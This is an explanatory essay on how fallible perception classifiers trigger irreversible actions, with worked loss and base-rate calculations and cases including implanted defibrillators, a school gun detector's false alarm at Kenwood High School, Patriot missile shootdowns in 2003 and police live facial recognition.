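# When a fallible perception classifier triggers an irreversible action

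## How a classifier's output comes to trigger an action that cannot be undone

A perception classifier is an algorithm that turns sensor data into a category, such as "gun", "hostile missile" or "shockable rhythm". Many classifiers only inform a person or sort photos. Others sit at a gate, the point in a larger system where the classifier's output decides whether an action goes ahead. In some of these systems the action is irreversible, meaning there is no practical way to undo its main harm, even if someone finds the error at once. Implanted defibrillators, gun-detecting cameras and air-defence batteries all have such a gate, and their classifiers sometimes make mistakes. Anyone who designs or judges such a system has to decide how much error is acceptable and what should stand between the classifier and the action.

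### From sensor to action

These systems share a chain of stages, though in practice some stages are merged or repeated. A sensor first records a signal, such as a voltage, an image or a radar echo. The classifier turns the recording into a score, which is usually higher the more the case resembles the category of interest. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the case as positive. Most designs then include some confirmation, meaning any further check between the alarm and the action, whether by sensor, test, delay, person or outside evidence. The action follows, sometimes with a last chance to abort before it takes effect.

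The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, follows the chain closely. It is a small device with leads running into the heart, and its main purpose is to end ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering of the heart's pumping chambers that kills within minutes. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe their own company's design in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*. Electrodes pick up the heart's electrical signal, and circuits amplify and filter it. The device measures the interval between successive beats and labels it fast or slow against a programmed rate, by default 200 beats a minute for the most dangerous band of rhythms. The score is the number of fast labels among the latest ten. A score of eight crosses the threshold, which opens an episode and starts a timer. If the score drops below six, the timer goes back to zero.

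If the fast rhythm outlasts the timer, optional tests called discriminators check whether the heart rate jumped or climbed gradually (a gradual climb suggests a normal response of the body), whether the intervals between beats are regular, and whether the beats match a stored template of the patient's normal rhythm. Unless these tests block treatment, the device starts rapid pacing or begins charging for a shock.

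An implanted defibrillator takes some seconds to charge, which leaves a chance to abort the shock. A physician can program the device to deliver the shock regardless (committed) or to check the rhythm again first (noncommitted). *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* describes a device that checks the next five beats. This check can fail to stop an unnecessary shock. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* reports the case of a 40-year-old woman who had a fast rhythm that needed no shock. Her device correctly withheld treatment for 127 seconds, but then her heart rate jumped into the fibrillation range and the device began to charge. Her heart then slowed, and five beats at a normal rate would have cancelled the shock. But her device also had a monitoring-only zone between 120 and 183 beats a minute. Her rate fell into that zone, where no beat could count as normal, and she received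 the first of six shocks.

A school gun detector goes through the same stages, with people involved in several of them. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that checks footage from existing security cameras for objects resembling firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the software estimates the likelihood of a threat, alerts that meet a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff, and the staff pass some on to school officials, who decide whether to involve the police. Schools can also monitor the alerts themselves, according to *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025).

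In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school district's safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only of validated ones, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). On October 20, 2025, armed officers came to Kenwood High School even though the staff had cancelled the alert. The system sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and the reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, reported it directly to the school's police officer. The first patrol arrived at 7:23. Four teenagers, one of whom had been eating Doritos, allege in a lawsuit that officers drew guns on them and handcuffed them.

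Air defence leaves less time. The ground radar of Patriot, a US Army missile system, searches the sky, detects and tracks objects, helps to classify and identify them, and guides the interceptor after launch. The crew can set identification to automatic or manual. They can set engagement to semiautomatic, in which a person has to order the launch, or automatic, in which the computer starts it unless a person intervenes. A misclassification can lead the system to shoot down a friendly aircraft, as happened in the Iraq war in 2003. After launch, any abort has to come while the missile is still in flight.

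Designs differ in what happens if nothing intervenes, and each default reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. An ICD treats a fast rhythm unless a discriminator withholds treatment. Zanker and colleagues describe a further timer that, when switched on, overrides the discriminators if the fast rhythm goes on too long. Under the Baltimore County procedure, by contrast, police are not sent unless a person validates the alert.

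The classifiers in these chains work in very different ways. Anyone could apply the eight-out-of-ten rule with pencil and paper. Software that recognises objects in video usually relies on a deep neural network, a model with millions or billions of numerical parameters that a training algorithm has adjusted to fit labelled examples. An engineer can trace why a counting rule fired, but this is much harder with a large network. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, concludes that engineers cannot find a network's errors by inspecting its internals, which affects how they have to test it. The decision at the gate follows the same logic for both kinds of classifier, because in each case a number crosses a threshold and some of the crossings are mistakes.

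### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Each case is either positive or negative, and the system treats it as one or the other, so there are four possible outcomes. For a gun detector, these are a true positive (a gun that sets off an alarm), a miss (a gun that does not), a false alarm (an alarm without a gun) and a true negative (no gun and no alarm). Somebody first has to decide what counts as positive. Igbonoba reports that alerts in the Robinson school district in Texas were set off by a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard rifle. A vendor could reasonably count the toy gun as a correct detection of a gun-shaped object, but for a system that sends armed police it is a false alarm, because sending them is right only if the weapon is real.

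With TP, FN, FP and TN for the numbers of true positives, misses, false alarms and true negatives, the basic measures are:

- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all cases that are in fact positive that the system flags
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of all cases that are in fact negative that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct

An officer on the way to a school would want to know the detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Precision depends on the classifier and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive, so a detector can have high sensitivity and mediocre precision. *"Real-world" performance of the Confirm Rx™ SharpSense AF detection algorithm* cites validation results for one heart monitor's original algorithm for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the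 heart's upper chambers. The algorithm caught 94% of episodes, but only 64% of its detections were correct.

A classifier's score is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, a share p are truly positive. If it is calibrated, about 900 of a thousand sightings with a score of 0.9 should be guns. According to the students' lawsuit, as Matthews reports it, the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm at Kenwood. Maryland's inspector general for education found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required police notification. These figures do not settle whether the score was calibrated, because they do not include the scores of all the other alerts, and some of those alerts showed replica weapons. But if many of the other alerts also scored around 90%, the score was not the probability of a real gun and at best ranked one sighting above another.

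Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. At the bottom of the scale, every case counts as positive, so sensitivity and false-positive rate are both 100%, while at the top both are zero. Plotting sensitivity against false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from one corner of the graph to the opposite one. A designer can reach any point on the curve by moving the threshold, but getting above the curve takes a better classifier or more information about the case.

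The template test in the Boston Scientific ICD calculates how closely the current beats match the patient's normal ones, as a percentage, and classes a rhythm as dangerous if the match falls below a threshold, by default 94%. Raising the threshold catches more of the dangerous rhythms but also misclassifies more of the harmless ones. Zanker and colleagues advise setting it above the match values from the patient's earlier dangerous episodes if the aim is to treat those, and below the values from the harmless ones if the aim is to leave those alone. If the dangerous episodes scored 60 to 85 and the harmless ones 92 to 99, a threshold of 90 would meet both aims. If one dangerous episode had scored 95, no threshold would meet both, and the physician would have to decide which error to accept more of.

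### The school-camera example

An invented gun detector will serve as the running example. Its numbers describe no real product.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sightings of people | 200,000 per school day |
| Real guns | 1 per 50 school days |
| Base rate | 1 in 10 million sightings |
| Sensitivity | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss from a false armed response | 1 |
| Loss from an unanswered gun | 100 |
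| Loss from making a second check | 0.02 |
| Real guns that pass the second check | 95% |
| False alarms that pass the second check | 5% |

The base rate follows from the first two rows, since 50 days at 200,000 sightings a day gives 10 million sightings. The losses have no natural unit, and only their ratios matter. A loss of 100 for an unanswered gun means the people running the system consider it as bad as 100 false armed responses. Reasonable people could put that ratio much higher or lower.

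### Why irreversibility changes the problem

Many uses of classifiers tolerate errors because people can correct them later. If a spam filter misfiles a message, the user can retrieve it, and the correction may improve the filter. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers errors that cannot be repaired, such as a deadly crash, which a self-driving car cannot make up for by driving more safely afterwards. A system that learns by trial and error would learn from such errors only after causing the harm. Plaut proposes pessimism under uncertainty, which means preferring inaction to a risky action when the evidence is insufficient.

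Average accuracy is a poor guide here, particularly when the cases that matter are rare. In the school-camera example, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.99999% of sightings correctly and miss every gun. The National Academies committee, which described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, compared a leading vision algorithm's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with the error rate of one in a billion that is a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is only a loose one, because the benchmark counts photographs and safety standards often count hours of operation. The committee's more relevant finding is that machine-learning components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Training typically minimises the total error over many examples, so a network can fail on every instance of a very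 rare kind of case with little effect on the total. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a grading scheme for software agents, rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, closing a case as semi-reversible, wiring funds as irreversible, and filing a regulatory report as irreversible with legal effect. Physical actions vary too. A missile strike cannot be undone. A needless ICD shock hurts and can leave a patient anxious or depressed, but the patient usually survives. Officers can remove the handcuffs within minutes of a mistaken detention, but the effects can last much longer.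 A month after the Kenwood incident, one of the students was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had apprehended him, his grandfather told The Baltimore Banner. Drawn guns also create some risk of a shooting, which could not be undone.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible, which limits where Plaut's pessimism applies. It suits a surgical robot that can safely stop and wait for the surgeon, but if an ICD withholds its shock during ventricular fibrillation, the patient will probably die. In January 2025, a 17-year-old gunman killed a 16-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. Matthews describes a lawsuit alleging that Omnilert's software was running at the time and failed to identify the handgun before the first shots. No court has established this, and even a correct alert might have come too late to help. But the possibility that an alert could have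 helped is reason enough to count a miss as a harm in its own right, as the school-camera example does by assigning it a loss of 100.

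## Listing the losses and choosing the mildest action that works

Before anyone tunes a classifier, somebody has to write down what each outcome would cost and who would bear it. A table of these losses has one cell for each of the four outcomes. With the numbers from the school-camera example, it looks like this:

| | Real gun | No gun |
|---|---|---|
| Armed response | 0 (officers and bystanders still face a dangerous confrontation) | 1 (the student whom officers stop, the family, students who see it) |
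| No response | 100 (students and staff within reach of the gun) | 0 |

Each column compares the two actions, so people may still suffer where the table shows a zero. The 100 stands for the harm that an armed response would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the shooting. If police usually arrive after the shooting is over, the figure should be lower. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a preventive drug that gives 1% of patients a serious side effect, about as bad as a heart attack. If the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it makes sense only for patients whose risk is at least 10%. If it lowers the risk by a fifth, the minimum is 5%.

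It also matters whether both kinds of error harm the same people. School cameras give every student some protection and expose every student to some risk of a false stop, although that risk may be higher for some than for others. Passengers on an airliner passing a missile battery risk a false strike and may get no protection in return. Adding up the losses hides this difference, so the table should show who bears each loss as well as its size.

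### Finding a loss ratio

Few people can say offhand how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies would be acceptable to find one high-grade cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a miss as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. A school board could ask how many students, at most, armed officers should stop to find one who has a gun. An answer of 101 would give the 100-to-1 ratio in the school-camera example.

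How many false alarms people will accept to catch one more case depends heavily on who is asked. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered patients and health professionals a choice between two scans for bowel cancer. The enhanced scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people but raised more false alarms, each of which led to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer found. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer, so the true figure may be higher. The researchers had told patients that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 case in 500, but patients may not have worked out that 4,250 colonoscopies would then cause eight or nine perforations.

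Other surveys give very different ratios. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, participants accepted 205 extra false positives for each life saved. The same paper cites one breast-cancer study that found a figure of about 48, and another in which 63% of women considered 500 or more reasonable. Differences in the diseases and the questions probably explain part of the spread.

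In criminal justice, public opinion also conflicts with legal tradition. The US Supreme Court has often quoted the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer (Wilson Center for Science and Justice, *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*). But Garrett and Mitchell (2023) surveyed more than 12,000 people for *Error Aversions and Due Process* and found that a majority of Americans rate false convictions and false acquittals as equally bad. A police department that took its loss ratio from a poll could therefore adopt one that the courts would reject.

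Surveys are still useful for finding a plausible range of ratios. The designer can then repeat the analysis with the lowest and highest. If the same design is best both times, nobody has to settle the exact ratio. Otherwise the choice is political or ethical, and an accountable person or body should make it openly.

### When people refuse to set a price

Many people object that a death or a wrongful imprisonment can't be assigned a value. In the bowel-cancer experiment, a quarter of the participants would not give up better cancer detection for fewer false alarms at any rate offered. Some refused because they had not pictured the harm false alarms do. When Boone and colleagues showed the refusers more about the consequences, about a third of them began to trade.

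Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody states it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* gives these ratios for a classifier that refers suspicious samples for further examination. Referring every sample with at least a 5% probability of cancer treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary examination, while a 30% threshold implies a ratio of about 2.3. A designer who refuses to state a ratio still builds one into the software, where it is harder to challenge. Even the designer does not know the ratio if the classifier's scores are not calibrated.

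This reply shows that the system makes a trade-off, but cannot show that the trade-off is morally acceptable. Someone may believe that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong no matter how much it improves safety, and the existence of a threshold does not refute that belief.

An alternative that takes the belief more seriously is to set a fixed limit on one kind of error and minimise the other kind within it. A school district could allow at most one false armed response a year and look for the design that misses the fewest guns under that limit. The limit stops small benefits to many people from outweighing an individual's losses. It is also easier to audit, because anyone can count false armed responses.

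But fixed limits do not remove the trade-off. Suppose that allowing one fewer false response a year means missing one more gun every ten years. A district that chooses the stricter limit then treats a missed gun as no worse than ten false responses. The district also needs to set a minimum sensitivity, because a detector that never raised an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms. If no available classifier can meet both requirements, the district should not connect one to an armed response.

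### What it is worth to wait

The loss table so far assumes that the system must decide now. This leaves out the value of waiting when an action is irreversible and more information is on the way, which two economics papers showed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, studied activities that permanently damage the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. They overlook that they may know more later, and that they can use this knowledge only if the forest is still there.

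The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, works through a similar choice. Clearing a forest yields 140, while keeping it yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. A planner who waits to find out can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, getting 320 or 140. Committing now to keep it for ever risks getting only 60, and clearing it now rules out the 320.

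The same reasoning applies to an air-defence crew tracking an object that is hostile with probability 0.6. Suppose that a false strike and an unanswered attack each carry a loss of 10. Waiting reveals whether the object is hostile, but carries a loss of 1 if it is, because the crew then has less time to respond.

| Choice | Loss if hostile (0.6) | Loss if not hostile (0.4) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
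| Strike now | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Never strike | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Wait, then decide | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strike now, if the crew can undo a false strike for 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The expected loss from waiting is 3.4 lower than from striking now, and this difference is the value of keeping the option open. If the crew could undo a false strike at a loss of 1, striking now would have an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and become the better choice. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Estimating the loss involved in correcting an error is therefore more useful than labelling an action reversible or irreversible.

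Striking now can be the better choice even though the crew cannot undo it. If delay causes a loss of d when the target is hostile, waiting has an expected loss of 0.6d. Striking now has an expected loss of 4.0, so the crew should strike at once if d is above about 6.7. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the equivalent rule for business investment: commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of waiting.

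The expected loss from waiting depends on how bad a successful attack would be. If the only danger in waiting is that the attack gets through, an expected loss of 1 means a 10% chance of losing 10. If a successful attack meant losing 100 instead, the same 10% chance would make the expected loss 10, and the crew should strike at once.

Delay also gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty, according to the OECD chapter. Waiting would then add an expected loss of 0.6, and the crew would still face a loss of 4.0 from striking. Imperfect information can justify waiting if it is reliable enough. If the wait produces a reading that is equally reliable for hostile and harmless targets, and every wrong reading leads to a loss of 10, the reading must be right more than 66% of the time to justify the wait.

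Sometimes waiting also causes irreversible harm, as when an ICD withholds its shock during ventricular fibrillation. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, while acting late allows more warming.

The results from 1974 cover all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to launch a missile. Later economists questioned whether they also hold when a decision-maker can choose how much to do. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that they usually hold, apart from two cases it considers special. A designer who can choose between several strengths of action should still work out the losses for each, since the prospect of better information does not always favour doing less now.

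### Steps short of the full action

Most systems can do something between ignoring an alarm and taking the full action. The table gives possible steps for a defibrillator and a school camera.

| Step | Defibrillator | School camera | What the step gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Record the rhythm for a doctor | Keep tracking the person | Protection in the present case |
| Warn | Sound an alarm | Alert staff nearby | Surprise, and some attention to later warnings |
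| Hold | Charge, but delay the shock | Send officers to wait outside | Time, if the danger is real |
| Act in part | Try rapid pacing | Lock classroom doors | Some of the effect of the full action |
| Act in full | Deliver a shock | Send armed officers in | The chance to turn back |

The mildest action that works is the lowest step at which escalating further would not reduce the expected loss. Milder steps still cause losses, particularly if people use them more freely because they seem harmless. At a loss of 0.02 each, a hundred unnecessary checks add up to the same loss as two false armed responses.

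Wearable defibrillators, which are vests for patients at temporary risk of cardiac arrest, combine a warning with a hold. Before giving a shock, the vest vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders aloud. Patients can press a button to stop the shock unless they have lost consciousness, as they do in cardiac arrest. Kovacs, Burri and colleagues (2021), in *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, counted 10,653 alarms in a Swiss registry of 456 patients. They reviewed the 2,996 episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds and found a dangerous rhythm in only 111. They found no inappropriate shocks.

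This protection delays treatment, since the vest cannot deliver a shock until at least 30 seconds after it recognises a dangerous rhythm. False alarms also disturb patients. In *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024) recorded 3,019 false alarms in 78 of 134 patients in Berlin. Patients stopped 61% of these alarms by hand. Neither study found that patients with more alarms generally wore the vest less, but one Berlin patient stopped wearing it because of frequent false alarms and then died of sudden cardiac death. The button also doesn't prevent every unnecessary shock. Dang and colleagues found none among their patients, but they cite a pooled analysis in which about 2 in 100 patients received inappropriate treatment over three months.

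Rapid pacing is an example of partial action. Schuger, Joung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Antitachycardia Pacing in Primary Prevention Patients*, randomly assigned 2,595 patients with ICDs to receive either one burst of pacing before any shock or shocks alone. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) summarises the results. After five years, 14.6% of the patients in the pacing group had received a shock, compared with 19.4% of the others, but the total number of shocks did not differ significantly between the groups. Pacing ended 54% of the episodes but sped up the heart in 3.7%. Storms, which are clusters of dangerous rhythms, were more than twice as common in the pacing group, at 5.3 per 100 patients against 2.3.

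An earlier trial reported a much higher success rate for pacing. According to the American College of Cardiology, devices then began treatment sooner, so they paced some rhythms that would have stopped without help. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports that pacing ended 60 of 87 episodes, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have stopped on their own. A fair test of a milder step compares it with waiting as well as with the full action.

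### Time limits and aborts

A hold needs a time limit. Suppose each extra second adds a loss of 1 for the air-defence crew if the target is hostile. The expected loss per second is 0.6, and learning the truth saves 4.0, so waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of learning the truth in the next second is above 15%. The seconds already passed don't affect this calculation. The system also needs a default action in case the limit passes without an answer, just as an ICD delivers treatment when its override timer runs out.

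An abort can make an irreversible action partly reversible. Suppose the crew can launch at once and, if the target proves harmless, destroy the missile in flight with a loss of 1. If the abort always works, launching at once has an expected loss of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for waiting. If the abort works nine times out of ten, the average loss from a false launch is 1.9, and the expected loss from launching at once rises to 0.76. Launching at once is the better choice only if the abort succeeds in more than 94% of false launches.

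An abort succeeds only if someone discovers the error in time, the order reaches whoever can stop the action, and the mechanism works. At Kenwood High School, the abort failed because the principal had not seen the cancellation. A test of an abort should therefore cover all three steps, under the time pressure of a real case.

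## Estimating how many alarms will be false

The loss table gives the harm of each outcome but not how often it will happen. A designer can calculate the precision, which is the share of alarms that will be correct, from the classifier's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the base rate.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a system sees N cases, of which a share b are positive. With sensitivity s it raises N × b × s true alarms. With false-positive rate f it raises N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives

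precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to an alarm. In the school-camera example, 200,000 sightings a day at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produce 2 false alarms a day. One real gun per 50 days at a sensitivity of 90% produces an average of 0.018 true alarms a day. The precision is therefore 0.018 / 2.018, or about 0.9%. Over 50 school days, the staff would see about 100 false alarms and, most likely, one true alarm.

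The same rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds that an alarm is correct = b / (1 − b) × s / f

The first factor depends on the place and the second on the classifier. For the school camera, s / f is 0.9 / 0.00001, or 90,000. An alarm multiplies the odds of a gun by 90,000, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds start at 1 in 10 million, so they reach only about 0.009.

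This form also shows which improvements would help. A detector that caught every gun would raise the precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of 100 would raise it to 47%. For rare events, an alarm is more likely right than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below b × s, which for this school is 9 in 100 million.

### How errors add up

The expected number of false alarms is the false-positive rate, f, times the number of negative cases, n, so even a tiny rate can produce many false alarms when n is large. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For the school camera, this chance is about 86% each day.

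If the school buys the better detector, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10 million, it gets one false alarm every 50 days. A district that installs the same detector in 100 such schools is back to two false alarms a day. The precision is still 47%, because the district also has 100 times as many guns to find. Expanding a system therefore multiplies the number of people it wrongly affects, even if each alarm is just as likely to be correct.

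Errors are often not independent. A student who carries a camera tripod past ten cameras may set off ten false alarms in one day, and there may be none the next. This clustering doesn't change the long-run average, but it means a short trial may happen to contain no false alarms.

An error rate also needs a unit. If the rate of 1 in 100,000 applied to single video frames, and each sighting lasted 30 frames, the school could get up to 60 false alarms a day instead of 2. A buyer should ask whether a quoted rate is per frame, per person, per alarm or per hour.

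### When the base rate differs from the one in training

Developers often train a classifier on data with many more positive cases than it will meet in use, since a network shown one gun in 10 million images would learn little about guns. The scores may then be calibrated for the training data and far too high for the real setting. If the two settings differ only in their base rates, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

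new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the image. Suppose 1 training image in 10 showed a gun, so the old prior odds are 1 to 9. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a checkpoint where 1 sighting in 1,000 shows a gun, the new prior odds are 1 to 999, and the corrected odds are 9 × (1/999) / (1/9), or about 0.081, which gives a 7.5% probability of a gun. In the school, where the base rate is 1 in 10 million, the same score gives a probability of about 1 in 123,000.

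The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it cannot make the classifier better at telling guns from other objects. It also requires that both guns and other objects look the same at the school as in the training set. If the school's drama department has replica rifles and the training set had none, the corrected score will still be too high.

Because guns are so rare in the school, the original score would have to be about 0.999999 for a sighting to have an even chance of being a gun. Few test sets are large enough to show whether a score that close to 1 is calibrated.

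### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when a classifier designed for one base rate is used at another. The Patriot missile system was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance and published a short summary of a classified report.

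Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

But Patriot batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three crew members. According to the board, the system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. (In a third incident the error ran the other way, when a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery believed to be an enemy missile site.)

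The board's explanation starts with the number of chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units, each able to launch missiles. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. Many flights were out of a given unit's range, while others may have given it several chances to make an error. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations and noted that, with so many, even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

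The system made 2 errors in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000, and 2 errors in 11 engagements, a precision of 82%. Both rates rest on only two events, so the underlying error rates could have been several times higher or lower. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the system had destroyed them all and made the same two errors, its precision would have been 99.8%.

The automatic mode was designed for a situation more like that one. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the traffic is denser and more ambiguous. The Defense Science Board found that the largely automatic operating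 protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Suppose a system is calibrated for equal numbers of missiles and aircraft and gives a track a 99.9% probability of being a missile. If there are actually 4,000 aircraft for every missile, the corrected probability is about 20%.

Other safeguards should have caught the errors. The friend-or-foe system, in which an aircraft answers a coded radio signal, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars were weak, so a battery often had to rely on its own radar. The Army had also trained the operators to trust the software.

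The second shootdown followed an attempt to add a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. By Hawley's account, the interceptor's own seeker found no missile and homed in on the F-18.

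If Hawley is right, the system did not mistake the F-18 itself for a missile, which differs from the board's brief description. A designer would then need to count false tracks as well as misclassified aircraft. The number of false tracks would depend on how many radars were operating close together, and the chance that one led to a death would depend partly on how many friendly aircraft were nearby.

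The board recommended repairing the friend-or-foe system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. The corridors would help even with an unchanged classifier, by keeping friendly aircraft away from places where the system might fire. During the war, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission. Hawley notes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

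### Live face recognition

In live face recognition, most alarms are correct. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find, and alerts officers if the similarity score is above a threshold. Officers then decide whether to approach the person.

From June to October 2026, police in Western Australia tried live facial recognition in 100 deployments. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of all faces scanned and so estimates a passer-by's chance of being picked out by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert, and the person the officer is about to stop, need the share of alerts that were incorrect, which is 3.1%.

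The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists figures for each deployment of live facial recognition in London. The rows from 6 January to 16 October add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, of which 17 were false. The "False Alert Rate" column divides the number of false alerts by the number of faces. In Croydon on 9 January, one of nine alerts was false, so 11% of alerts were false, but the column shows 0.01%.

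| System | True alarms | False alarms | Cases per false alarm | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-camera example, 50 days | 0.9 | 100 | 100,000 sightings | 0.9% |
| Western Australia Police Force, 2026 | 283 | 9 | 153,000 faces | 97% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2026 | 2,861 | 17 | 274,000 faces | 99.4% |

Most of the difference in precision between the London system and the school camera comes from the base rate. About 1 face in 1,600 in London led to a correct alert, while only 1 sighting in 10 million at the school shows a gun. The school camera's false-positive rate is less than three times the London system's. With the school camera's rate, the London deployments would have produced about 46 false alerts instead of 17, and the precision would still have been 98%.

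A trial at London railway stations had a similarly low error rate but had produced no correct alerts by June 2026. British Transport Police had by then scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert, according to Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology (*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). The trial ended with over 500,000 faces scanned, still one false match, and no arrests directly from the system (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). At the Metropolitan Police's rate, the first 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 correct alerts. Either far fewer people on the watchlist passed through the stations or the software missed them, and the published totals are not enough to tell which.

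A limit on errors per face can therefore permit very low precision. British police guidance suggests a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 4,650 false alerts in 2026, and 38% of all alerts would have been correct. In Western Australia, 17% of alerts would have been correct.

The police themselves decide which alerts to record as true. About 50 of the London alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of them were false, the precision would still be almost 98%. A true alert does not always justify an arrest. The Western Australian trial led to 122 arrests from 292 alerts, partly because many alerts concerned registered sex offenders whom officers only needed to check on.

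False alerts have so far done limited harm in London, because officers check before they act. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts total alerts at 2,077, so about 0.5% were false.

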